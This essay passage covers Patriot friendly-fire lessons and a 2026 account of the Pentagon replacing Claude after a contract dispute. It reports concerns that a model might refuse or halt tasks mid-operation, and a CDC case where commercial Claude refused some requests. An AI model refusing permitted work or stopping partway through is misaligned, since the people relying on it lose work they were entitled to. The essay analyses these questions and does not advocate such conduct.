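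The restriction also proved easier to impose than to lift. Hawley wrote in January 2017, almost 14 years later, that similar limits were still in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. Such limits do little harm when nobody is firing missiles at American troops. In a large missile attack, however, the Air Force would have to delegate the authority again, and it would be better to practice this beforehand than to argue about it during the attack.

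### What the Patriot inquiries changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, called Patriot's missile defense in the war "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. No missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. This evidence is much better than what the Army had for its first claims about Patriot in 1991. However, the board noted that these missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Iraqi missiles of 1991, did not break up in flight.

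Despite its praise, the board examined the friendly-fire losses separately and blamed them on three shortcomings. First, the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not share their tracks reliably, which left some batteries largely isolated. Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but friendly aircraft had outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

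The board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. But it expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time. Close human control can slow the defense in a mass attack, which makes the recommendation harder to follow in the wars the board expected. The board did not specify how many targets a crew could control before it should hand the work back to the software.

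Outside experts disagreed about how much control operators could take. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more control without slowing the process too much. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worried that major changes could slow future operations. He also said that Patriot had likely saved hundreds of lives, which is possible but hard to check. Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, said the board had confirmed that the system performed as designed. As with Aegis, the system could have performed as designed and still had a serious design problem.

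The Army had received warnings before the war. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft. Engineers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had described the general dangers of relying on such automation. After the war, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

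So the Army could have restricted automatic mode in peacetime with almost no downside. Patriot's reputation after 1991 probably made this hard to argue for, because an officer who proposed it would have been using test results to argue against an apparent wartime success.

After 2003, the Army accepted that the system can be wrong, which Hawley considers its most important change. The Army also added more oversight of decisions to fire, introduced Weapon Safe and updated the software to correct problems from the war. It began training crews on incidents like the shootdowns and teaching them to question the system's classifications.

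Other problems remained, including the short training and frequent personnel moves that Hawley had criticized. The Defense Science Board had expected a newer system, MEADS, to replace Patriot by about 2015, but the United States decided not to buy it and still relies on Patriot. Friendly fire also still occurs, as in the Kuwait shootdown of 2026.

### The Ukrainian F-16

Ukraine may also have had a Patriot accident. On August 26, 2024, one of its first F-16s crashed during a large Russian missile and drone attack, killing the pilot, Oleksii Mes. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, said a Ukrainian Patriot had shot it down. The military opened an investigation but did not confirm her claim at the time. President Zelensky dismissed the commander of the Air Force four days after the crash, without publicly blaming him for it. The timing is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of what brought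 down the jet.

Whatever the cause, Ukraine did not give up its Patriots. It could have introduced smaller restrictions without announcing them, such as keeping F-16s out of certain areas or requiring crews to call the Ukrainian Air Force before firing at anything that might be an aircraft. A blanket ban would have been much more dangerous for Ukraine than the 2003 ban was for the United States, because Iraq's missile attacks were ending when the US Air Force imposed it, while Russia was still firing ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities.

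## How the Pentagon removed Claude during the war with Iran

The US military kept using Aegis and Patriot after fatal errors, but in 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude, Anthropic's language model, because of a dispute over contract terms. On February 27, one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop using the model. The removal took about seven months, and by several accounts the military used Claude in operations against Iran for nearly all of that time.

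### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that a new agreement had to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, describes the talks in detail.

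In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said it was unclear what the two bans covered, so the military would have to negotiate individual cases with Anthropic or risk having Claude unexpectedly block a task. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, the Pentagon's objection was reasonable, since an officer in combat can't wait for a company's approval.

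Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values. Still, its warning about reliability deserved some weight, because a manufacturer that says its product isn't ready for a job risks losing a sale.

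The quarrel grew worse after American forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about Claude's role in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this. The California ruling describes what appears to be the same incident and treats it as undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to the use.

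On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Rita Lin, the California judge, pointed out that invoking the Act would have meant Claude was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

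### The order and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, but said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label is for suppliers who might tamper with a product, and the government normally reserves it for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1.

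Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Lin found no evidence for this. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The removal could be orderly because Anthropic could not switch Claude off, so the Pentagon could keep using it while preparing a replacement. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Ukraine had neither advantage when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it in March 2025.

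Some civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had lost access within a week. The military had probably built more on Claude than these agencies, but it also had explicit permission to wait.

### What the Pentagon had to replace

Removing a language model from a military network involves at least four jobs, and each can hold up the others.

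Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude came through other companies' products, so the department ordered contractors to report how much they relied on Claude, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that a contractor may also have to trace indirect uses.

Software that Claude helped write is harder to classify. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told the California court the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write code for a national security system. That makes sense in a dispute over terms, but if the Pentagon had suspected a fault in Claude, it would also have needed to check the code, which stays in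 the system after the model is removed.

Developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) in the Maven Smart System. One person familiar with the work told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

A replacement model may be just as capable and still break a workflow. Suppose a workflow uses the model to list the ships named in a report, then sends the list to map software. If the new model adds an explanatory sentence above the list, the software may reject the whole list. Engineers therefore have to retest every workflow, including any that a staff officer built without telling anyone.

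Any model that replaces Claude needs approval before the military can use it on a classified network. Cloud companies and the Pentagon ran security tests and evaluations on each new Claude model first. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting.

In February, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were in use only on unclassified systems. An administration official admitted to Axios that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because the other models were "just behind" in specialized government work. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from all three companies as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

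An IT contractor told Reuters in March that the Pentagon's technical staff hated the order to remove Claude because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI." He considered Claude the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Excel.

Michael gave a very different account in September. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Neither Michael nor the contractor gave test results, and each had a reason to describe the change as he did. Michael had written the memo justifying the designation, and the contractor worked with people affected by it.

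Many users also delayed. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Waiting was sensible when a settlement could make rebuilding dozens of workflows unnecessary, but it would be dangerous if the order concerned a suspected fault. Others complied because, as one official said, "no one wants to end their career over this."

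### Estimates and results

| Date in 2026 | Who | Estimate or claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth | Up to six months |
| March 5 | Pentagon chief information officer | 180 days |
| March | An IT contractor | Months just to recertify systems that run on Claude |
| March | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system that replaces an existing one |
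| September 10 | Michael | About 90% of the move complete, the rest by the end of the month |
| October 5 | A Pentagon official | Use of Anthropic's products had ceased |

The Pentagon missed its September 1 deadline by up to five weeks but finished much sooner than Saunders had estimated. His figure was probably too high for this case because he was describing the replacement of a whole system, and Maven's platform stayed in place. Pressure from senior leaders may also have sped up the approvals. It is unclear whether the Pentagon also shortened any of the tests.

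Accounts conflict on whether Maven had stopped using Claude. Michael said on September 10 that all of the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago," according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran in the week before the October 5 statement. The BBC report, carried by Prensa Libre, describes Claude as part of Maven.

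The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, some of whom may have had old information. Michael had promised to finish on time. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had switched the main version of Maven while some commands kept workflows that still used Claude. The Pentagon issued its statement only after the BBC asked about continued use of Claude, which makes it a little more likely that the sources were at least partly right.

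An official statement that use "has ceased" may also cover less than it seems to. When CNBC asked Michael on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so "for sort of war activities," for supply chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out other uses, such as finding security flaws in software. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

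### Two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws. The war gave the military more work that depended on Claude, but it made one of the courts less willing to interfere.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in an early decision on March 26. In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges, who weighed a financial risk to one company against court interference in the military's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict."

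Lin issued her final ruling on August 27, six months after the order. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Part of her evidence was that officials had not acted as if they feared Claude. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that is especially good at finding security flaws.

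The D.C. Circuit decided the other case for the Pentagon on September 25, by two votes to one. The law in that case covers any supplier who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The supplier's motive doesn't matter under that law, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judges accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions."

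The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model that refused a task halfway through would be a problem for a commander, but the evidence that Claude would do this in combat was weak. The government's main example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

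Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but they did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. MeriTalk calls the result mixed for the company.

The case was still open in early December. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear it. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request and argued that Hegseth had made his decision before he found reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government asked the court on November 18 to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed several similar rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s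 Case Next?*).

Meanwhile, other parts of the government are working more closely with Anthropic. On December 1, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that the company had begun offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector cybersecurity teams on a government cloud service. It is unclear whether Pentagon teams can use it.

### How far the case applies to a faulty system

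Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the slow removal showed that such models are not "plug and play." She is right that Claude was hard to take out of Maven. But the Pentagon took seven months with permission to go slowly, and it might have finished sooner if it had been frightened. The Marine Corps said as early as March 20 that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*), though it may have had little to remove.

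The military probably kept using Claude for so long during the war partly because it depended on Claude and partly because, as Lin's findings suggest, officials did not believe Claude would sabotage them and so saw little danger in keeping it. A minister who truly suspected that a targeting model was choosing the wrong buildings could not leave it running for seven months just because the contract allowed it.

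Nobody had found a fault in Claude, so engineers could also use its answers as a reference for checking ChatGPT's. They could give both models the same 500 intelligence reports and investigate wherever the answers differed. If they had suspected that Claude was faulty, they could not have known from a difference alone which model was wrong, and people would have had to check the reports.

The Pentagon mostly replaced Claude with other AI, though a few staff used spreadsheets instead. The case therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a military could return to manual work.

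The timing also made the replacement easier. The 38 days of strikes that Stanley counts probably ended in early April, and the Pentagon was still testing replacements in June. So Claude was available during what was probably the heaviest bombing, and the military did most of the replacing afterwards. Because the United States was not fighting for survival, it could also have slowed its campaign if the new models had performed poorly, an option Ukraine does not have.

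Claude's removal is good evidence against the strongest claim about dependence, that a state at war cannot replace an AI model its military relies on. Claude was the first advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, its users liked it, and the department was at war. The Pentagon still replaced it in less than a year, and no public report connects the change to a failed operation.

### Several suppliers

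Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since another company's model might have overtaken it. The Pentagon now plans to use several models.

Keeping a second model in use helps mainly because the slow work is done before the crisis. Suppose it takes four months to certify a replacement, three to rebuild the workflows and one to train the users. An army that starts after the order and does these jobs in sequence needs eight months. If a second model is already on the classified network and handles a tenth of the work, it is already certified, engineers have tested the workflows on it, and some staff know how it behaves. Moving the rest of the work might take days or weeks.

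Keeping a second model ready takes work every day. If the army has 200 workflows and wants each to run on two models, it has to test 400 combinations, and retest 200 of them whenever one supplier releases a new version. It also needs spare computing capacity, because if three suppliers share the work equally and one drops out, each of the others has to handle 50% more. An army that pays for a second model but never uses it for real work may find in an emergency that its workflows no longer run on it.

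A second supplier is much less useful if its model makes the same mistakes. Suppose two models each judge whether a building is a school, and each is wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04% of cases (0.02 × 0.02), and a staff that investigates every disagreement would catch 98% of either model's errors. But if half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same outdated map in their training data, both are wrong about 1% of the time, or 25 times as often, and the staff would catch only about half of the errors.

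Models from different developers could plausibly share flaws because developers train them on much of the same public text and imagery. In the Vals AI test of simulated operations, leading American and Chinese models could not reliably tell military targets from civilian ones. A government that removed one of these models for that reason could easily buy a replacement with the same flaw.

Models inside one platform also rely on the same data. If Maven shows a friendly unit in the wrong place, every language model that uses the map will have the wrong location. Having three model suppliers would not fix this error, so the staff would need a second map.

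Replacement suppliers may also impose similar limits. OpenAI, one of the companies that replaced Anthropic, says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two closely resemble the limits Anthropic refused to drop. The wording may differ in ways that matter to the Pentagon, but if the department strictly enforced its "all lawful uses" policy, it could face the same dispute again.

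A supplier can also pause its models for its own safety reasons. In September 2026, as the Pentagon was finishing its move away from Claude, OpenAI announced a pause in tool use by its most capable models. Tool use includes searching databases and operating other software, which is much of what a command staff wants from a model. It is unclear whether the pause affected military users. A copy running on the Pentagon's own classified network might have kept working, as Claude did, while one running on OpenAI's servers might have suddenly lost these functions. The Pentagon can find out in advance by asking each supplier which models would keep working if the company paused them everywhere else.
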